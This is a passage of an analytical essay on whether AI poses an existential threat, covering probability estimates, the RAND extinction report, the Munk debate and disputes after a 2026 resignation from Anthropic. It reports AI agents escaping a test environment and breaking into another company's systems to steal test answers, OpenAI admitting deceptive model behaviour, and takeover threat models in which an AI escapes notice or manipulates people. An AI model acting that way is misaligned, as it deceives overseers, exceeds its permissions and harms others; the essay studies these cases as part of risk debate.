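The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that there might be ways to survive that nobody has listed. For example, many powerful AI systems might hold each other in check, even if humans controlled none of them. Overlooking such possibilities makes the estimate too high, whereas Carlsmith's method makes it too low because it misses any route to catastrophe outside its premises. Dung therefore proposed treating the two estimates as upper and lower bounds. If the lower bound were above the upper one, at least one estimate would be wrong.

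Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle and were willing to add a fifth story. If that story had a 50% chance of working, it would halve their middle estimate from 6% to 3%. But they doubted that they had missed much. They argued that if you list the obvious reasons why a friend might skip your party, the real reason will seldom be missing. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why people skip parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside machines more capable than itself.

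Dung's bounds also account only for missing stories. If Carlsmith's probabilities are too high, 5% is not a lower bound, and if the survival probabilities are too high, 6% is not an upper bound. Combining the methods is still a good idea, since each includes possibilities that the other tends to leave out.

Kate Vredenburgh raised a different problem in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Competition with AI might leave people alive but permanently poor, or the harm might be accumulative in Kasirzadeh's sense, with no single development raising the danger much. Cappelen and colleagues replied that their long time frame already allows for slow extinction, but conceded that their definition leaves out permanently low welfare.

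### Asking whether extinction is possible

In a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether AI could cause human extinction, but did not estimate how likely this was. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it on nuclear war, engineered diseases and the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases.

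Each scenario had to account for the last survivors, because humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000. The researchers thought it very unlikely that existing nuclear arsenals could kill everyone. They found no scenario in which AI could definitely cause extinction, but they could not rule out the possibility. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, get people to help it or escape their notice, and keep running without people to maintain it.

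This is useful even without a probability, because it shows which abilities to watch for and gives specialists something definite to dispute. Brown reports that Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, imagines an AI making new organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that making a virus involves getting the order, temperature and environment right, and that one misplaced piece can ruin it. People can investigate how hard that step is more easily than they can investigate a bare estimate of 10%.

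Sienicki and Sienicki also decline to give a probability. They warn that evidence for one step towards extinction does not support the whole sequence. An AI that can design a virus may be unable to release it, and a released virus may leave survivors who recover.

A one in ten chance and a one in a billion chance are both "possible", but a government would respond to them very differently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes much work on catastrophic AI risk for exploring scenarios without stating probabilities, which makes it hard to decide which safeguards should come first or how much risk to accept. RAND's question is also narrower than existential risk, which includes a permanent dictatorship even if it doesn't kill everyone.

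### Are the numbers good enough to use?

After Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate became world news in September 2026, with coverage including the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that Hubinger was giving a personal view about future systems and thought the risk from current models was low. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate the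 risk.

Hinton's two remarks sum up Narayanan and Kapoor's concern well. In a 2024 essay, they argued that governments should not base policy on such probability estimates. They say a good estimate of risk can come from past cases or from a well-tested theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids, because they can count craters and calculate orbits. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how reliable that judgement is for events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an intuition is not such a reason, even if it is expressed as a percentage.

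Forecasts of very unlikely events are hard to check. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the event does not occur, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.0001, and someone who gave it one in a million gets almost none. The scores hardly differ, even though one estimate is 10,000 times the other. We would need results from hundreds or thousands of similar questions to tell which forecaster was better, and there are not that many separate existential risks to ask about.

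*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, since people often have to decide before better estimates are available, as NASA did about *Challenger*. A government that refuses to estimate the risk but allows development to continue is still acting as if the risk were low enough to accept.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that every decision should depend on the number. The tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction from AI. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. For a decision like that, the exact probability hardly matters. It matters much more for a proposal to halt AI development, which would cost far more and might look sensible if the probability were 10% but excessive if it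 were 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against basing such a proposal on a survey median. The numbers are more useful for showing how far people disagree, which words such as "serious" and "unlikely" can hide.

Critics also complain that nobody could refute these forecasts. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Brown that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

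Hubinger's estimate is hard to test, but so are all moderately low probabilities, including a sceptic's 0.1%. Suppose you think the true risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, your confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%, even ignoring survivorship bias, because survival was likely on either view. It would be odd to conclude from this that nobody may have an opinion about such probabilities.

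A better response is to test the reasons behind a forecast. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find earlier events that should change their estimates of extinction, which yielded 75 questions. Answers to such questions can show long before 2100 that someone's reasoning is going wrong, though the adversarial collaboration suggests that a single answer will rarely change an estimate much.

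### Old forecasts and the progress of AI

Before the tournament, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about the future of AI in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median date for human-level AI was between 2040 and 2050, and the experts expected superintelligence within another 30 years. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI would be able to replace human labour in general by 2070. They also gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, while the tournament's experts gave 9%.

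None of these dates has arrived, but AI's progress in mathematics has made the later ones look much too cautious. AI soon progressed beyond Olympiad problems, and by September 2026 people were using it to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, the L.A. Times reported. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue at its current pace until AI was improving itself, according to the Financial Express.

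Forecasts like Pachocki's are about what AI will be able to do, whereas Hubinger's is about whether it will kill everyone. Someone could expect AI to start improving itself next year and think it would be safe, or expect this to take decades and still be very worried.

The sceptics' mistakes about capability count against their low estimates of catastrophe to the extent that those estimates depended on slow progress. Three comparisons give a rough idea of how much. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. In Carlsmith's calculation, treating the first premise as certain raises the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 8%. In the survival stories with even odds for each layer,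 removing the chance that the science proves too hard raises the probability from 6% to 12.5%.

These increases are large enough to matter, but they would still leave a sceptic's estimate below Hubinger's. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and how well people would respond, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about either. The calculations also leave the remaining steps unchanged. Faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards and pass laws, which would make those steps more dangerous. But AI that can prove hard theorems might also help with safety research, as some of the tournament's teams argued.

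A forecast of an AI takeover within three years would be easier to test than Hubinger's estimate. The wait would be short, and people could survive a takeover and notice it, which would reduce survivorship bias. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance at 50% and another at 1%, and you think each is equally likely to be right. If three years pass without a takeover, your confidence in the 50% figure should fall from a half to about a third.

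## Why the question is called pointless, and the replies

Some people think that arguing over whether a technology is an existential threat is a waste of time. They may say that the claim is empty, that the dispute is only about words, that nobody can test the claim, that nobody can settle it until the technology exists, or that it draws attention away from harm already happening. Answering one of these complaints usually does little to answer the others.

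People who call the question empty tend to say that AI is an existential threat if it turns out to be one. The remark is common, but nobody seems to have published it as a position. On an outcome definition it is true, but only because it would be true of anything. It doesn't follow that the question is empty. "The favourite will win if it comes first" doesn't help a gambler, but the gambler can still ask whether the favourite will win, look up its record and decide what odds to accept. On a possibility or conditional definition, the remark is false, because a technology can be a threat without ever causing a catastrophe.

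### Four scientists and one sentence

The complaint that the dispute is only about words is more serious, because some of it clearly is. Benthall comes closest to making this complaint. He says that the term "AI" has a lot of political influence but is imprecise, and he asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to human extinction. He doesn't conclude that defining the terms would end the disagreement. The Munk debate is a good test of whether it would, because four scientists spent an evening debating a single sentence.

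In Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that 92% of the audience said beforehand that they might change their minds, but hardly any did. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, so LeCun and Mitchell won, because the format rewards the side that gains votes. But the voting system had broken down and the organisers had to collect the final votes by email, so the shift may be noise.

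In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes argues that the speakers often talked past each other. One issue was whether to take a solution for granted, which he illustrates by comparison with a city's fire department. All four also kept arguing about dates and about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, though the motion mentioned no date or particular kind of AI. Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive in five to 20 years, partly because of progress in language models. LeCun gave similar dates for human-level AI but thought it would need different methods. Mitchell expected nothing dangerous in the foreseeable future but didn't say how long that was.

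Byrnes replies that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. He is right that the term fits, but the date still matters for deciding what to do, because a century might be long enough to learn how to deflect a meteor and five years might not be.

The speakers also drifted from whether there was a threat to what governments should do about it, which is a separate question. Byrnes, for example, thinks the risk is very large, but in 2023 he was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Confusing the two questions gives people who dislike a policy a reason to deny the risk.

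Mitchell also said, in both her opening and closing statements, that talk of existential risk was a dangerous distraction from problems such as misinformation and bias. That could be true even if AI did pose some existential risk, so it is not an argument against the motion.

### Giving up the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then to one side of it, then behind it. Once somebody points this out, there is nothing left to argue about. Cohnitz (2020) says in *Verbal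 Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

Chalmers's test is to stop using the disputed word and its near synonyms, then look for a remaining disagreement that was part of the original one. Roughly, settling the remaining disagreement either way should also settle the original. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to say without the word "planet", but people who argue about whether a defendant is a murderer can still disagree, without the word "murderer", about whether the defendant used the knife.

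The Munk speakers could have asked each other the questions below without using the words "existential threat", "risk" or "danger". The answers come from von Wendt's summary, which he admits is biased towards Tegmark and Bengio.

| Question | Tegmark and Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people build superintelligent AI in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
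| Would it seek power? | Yes | No, because people will make it docile | No, because AI has no will of its own |
| Could malicious people use AI to end humanity? | Yes | No, because good people will have better AI | No, because AI will not make existing threats much worse |

These are large disagreements about the world, and no definition will resolve them. Tegmark put the probability of catastrophe above 10%. LeCun thought it was as small as the probability of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. If the two figures cover the same period, they differ by a factor of at least ten million.

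Some of the argument does disappear if we follow Chalmers's suggestion to replace a disputed word with two new ones, each with a stated meaning. Let a "threat-1" be something that will probably cause a catastrophe, and a "threat-2" something that probably would if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. According to von Wendt, LeCun admitted that superintelligent AI could be dangerous but thought nobody would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one. So LeCun could perhaps call AI a threat-2 while denying that it is a threat-1. He and Tegmark would then agree about what unsafe AI would do, but still disagree about how likely people are to make it safe. Mitchell would reject both descriptions, so almost none of her disagreement with Tegmark is about what the word "threat" means.

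The test can fail for words so basic that nothing can replace them. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". Its speakers could disagree about morality, but they could not express the disagreement without that word. "Threat" is easy to replace, but the "value" in definitions of existential catastrophe may not be. Two people could really disagree about whether a comfortable, permanent dictatorship would destroy most of the future's value, even if they had no other way to express the disagreement.

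### The argument after Coxon's resignation

Some of the same confusions returned in 2026, with a much larger audience. In July, hundreds of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Brumfiel, they were trying to steal the answers to their test. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and his warnings reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic had no plan yet. Within a week, the heads of the big AI companies agreed that development needed to slow down.

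The warnings changed as people repeated them. Coxon had said that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, which runs until 2036. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, a forecast neither had made. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) objected to this kind of distortion. He pointed out that dangerous AI might exist by 2030 without being deployed, and that it would still have to defeat the safeguards and then kill everyone.

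Coxon's own wording was easy to misread. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, quotes him as saying that "there is a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" if development doesn't slow down. The claim contains a condition, a probability and a "could", and a reader who misses the condition will mistake advice about slowing down for a prediction.

The people who were alarmed had reasons beyond Hubinger's number. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Brumfiel that the agents in the July break-in clearly understood that they were solving their test in a way nobody intended, but did not seem to care. He added that humans have driven many species extinct without hating them, because the animals were in the way. Coxon, in a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), said that Anthropic fully understands the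 stakes but keeps going because it believes nobody else will act responsibly, and that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press. If he is right, we can't rely on the companies to stop when they see danger.

OpenAI nearly conceded this a week later. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

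The sceptics accepted that the break-in had happened but drew a different lesson from it. Mitchell blamed the people who failed to set up safe testing conditions, and objected to describing software as rogue agents that escape from their cages and scheme. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would bet money that the companies could prevent every such incident in future. Michael Hiltzik argued in the Los Angeles Times (*No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026) that we should worry about the humans rather than the machines, since OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards to see what would happen.

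Chalmers's test works well here too. If Hiltzik and Bourgon both stopped saying "rogue" and "on its own", they could agree that OpenAI switched off safeguards and that its agents then broke into another company. They could also agree that a careless company might start a catastrophe, whether they blamed the company or the AI. They would still disagree about whether people can control much more capable systems. Hiltzik thinks they can if they bother to, while Bourgon's comparison with extinct species suggests they might not be able to.

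Other sceptics asked where the fear came from. Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity* that many people in the industry believed in the danger before AI could do much. Zack Korman, who watched these ideas develop at Oxford, told them that too many thinkers interpret every event through a story they have told for over a decade. The writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed this story, and that journalists wrongly assume the people who build a technology must know best.

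A belief isn't false because people held it early, but if many researchers picked it up from the same few books and colleagues, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be. Korman's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on how many researchers agree, but it isn't an answer to Bourgon's point about how the agents behaved.

Some sceptics agreed with part of Coxon's warning. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found his account of the companies plausible and disconcerting. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks forecasters who put the risk of extinction well below 1% are probably closer to the truth than the pessimists. But she told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk are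 not the ones making the decisions. We can share that concern without accepting Hubinger's number.

### Can anyone test the claim?

Michael Vermeer, who worked on the RAND report on extinction, says predictions of extinction by AI look like forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies". The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that they all rely on critical assumptions that nobody can test. At the Munk debate, Mitchell called the fear of AI ungrounded speculation.

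Byrnes thinks Mitchell was asking for a mathematical model that past data had confirmed. He imagines astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships come closer to Earth each year. Nobody would have a confirmed model of what the aliens would do, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use aliens, but for the opposite purpose. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of their earlier essay, they ask whether you would believe them if they gave an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. You would want to see their evidence first. The two examples are consistent, because Byrnes's astronomers have evidence in the ships they can see. So a claim can be worth taking seriously without a confirmed model, but it needs some evidence comparable to seeing the ships. Bourgon sees the July break-in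 as a warning of this kind, whereas Mitchell sees it as a badly run test.

Nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true, but people will be able to check forecasts of smaller disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from the results for smaller ones.

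This is a partial test at best, because an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would not cause small disasters first. Huang's bet is easier to judge, at least if he loses. If companies try hard to stop their agents from breaking in and the agents keep succeeding, he was wrong.

### Waiting until the technology exists

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from the dangers people fear. He would worry much more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI doing so. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues come closest to saying we should wait. They wrote in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that the unknowns grow exponentially as we look further ahead, which makes it impractical to plan around distant forecasts.

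But they still called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without us only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. Building such an economy would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene.

This argument is reasonable, but it is about a technology that does not exist. Richards and colleagues work out what a superintelligent AI would need and infer that it would probably leave us alone. If they can do that now, other people can use similar reasoning to argue that it would not leave us alone. The checkpoints also help only if somebody decides in advance what to look for and how to respond. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might persuade people to build what it needs, but their main answer is to teach people to resist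 manipulation.

LaBossiere argues that not knowing whether a project is dangerous can be a reason to stop it. In LaBossiere's analogy, your neighbour insists that a project in their house might kill everyone on the street, and the other residents should stop it unless they know the neighbour is wrong. The analogy leaves out any good the project might do, and banning a project because of an unsupported fear seems too strict. Still, LaBossiere is right that ignorance doesn't automatically favour going ahead. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk.

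### Distraction from present harms

Other critics share Mitchell's complaint about distraction. Hiltzik says the warnings draw attention away from job losses and the environmental damage done by data centres. LaBossiere suspects companies of using extinction as a "scary red herring", and compares this to distracting people with threats of homicide to get away with robbery.

Richards and colleagues make the case most carefully. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Rules can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might make it harder for a dangerous system to emerge, but could also hinder efforts to promote transparency and prevent monopolies. They think some research on extinction should continue, and object only to making it a global priority alongside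 pandemics and nuclear war.

Byrnes replies that by this logic everything distracts from everything else, so climate change would distract from obesity. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a legislature can't deal with every problem at once and has to rank them. Byrnes also points out that the problems overlap. For example, it is hard to see what happens inside a large AI model, which makes it harder to fix both social media algorithms and out-of-control AI.

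There is a little evidence that governments can attend to both extinction risk and AI's more immediate harms. In October 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction made headlines, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. This evidence is not conclusive, because nobody knows what the order would have contained without the warnings.

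Byrnes has a better reply, which is that people who make this complaint are assuming the motion is false. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as he believes, the risk deserves attention even if other serious problems get less, whereas a negligible risk deserves none. So we need at least a rough answer to the question before we can tell whether it is a distraction.

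Richards and colleagues support this by comparing AI with asteroids. They note that governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes because a strike is so unlikely. But we know it is unlikely because astronomers investigated, and nobody has done anything comparable for AI. NASA has a project to assess the threat, and Broad and Metz report that it puts the risk this century of an impact that would endanger human existence at essentially zero.

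### Rules that act before the harm

Chalmers accepts that disputes about words are sometimes important, especially in law. Whether an act counts as murder may be partly a question about language, but a lot depends on the answer. The meaning of "existential threat" would matter in the same way if a law banned technologies that are existential threats. Under an outcome definition, nobody could show that the ban applied until the catastrophe had happened. If any possibility of catastrophe were enough, however remote, the law would ban almost every technology.

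Some documents should mention a danger even if it is very unlikely. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus for selling shares to the public that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to press reports that Hiltzik cites. He wonders whether the company was being prudent, boasting about its product's power or distracting investors from its losses. Whatever the motive, a prospectus is supposed to tell investors what could go wrong, so the warning does not commit Anthropic to predicting a catastrophe.

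The choice between judging by results and judging by probabilities has already affected one rule. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. By the company's own account, the threshold would not yet have applied if the policy had required observation.

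The threshold is about the pace of progress, not extinction, but it shows why a safety rule might include expectations. If the acceleration is dangerous, a company that waits to observe it has less time to prepare. The drawback is that someone, here Anthropic, has to decide what to expect, and a company that did not want to meet its own threshold could find reasons to expect less acceleration.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to a November report in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. An inspector could check for those traits without estimating the chance of extinction, and the ban could apply before anyone was hurt.

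But the list of traits still depends on a conditional claim, that systems with these traits would probably lead to something much worse if people kept developing them. If that claim is false, the law would ban useful systems for no benefit. Reason objected in a headline that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Supporters of the bill could reply that precursors have to exist before superintelligence does, so a ban on precursors may well cover some current systems. Whether it should depends on how likely those systems are to lead to superintelligence, and what would happen if they did.
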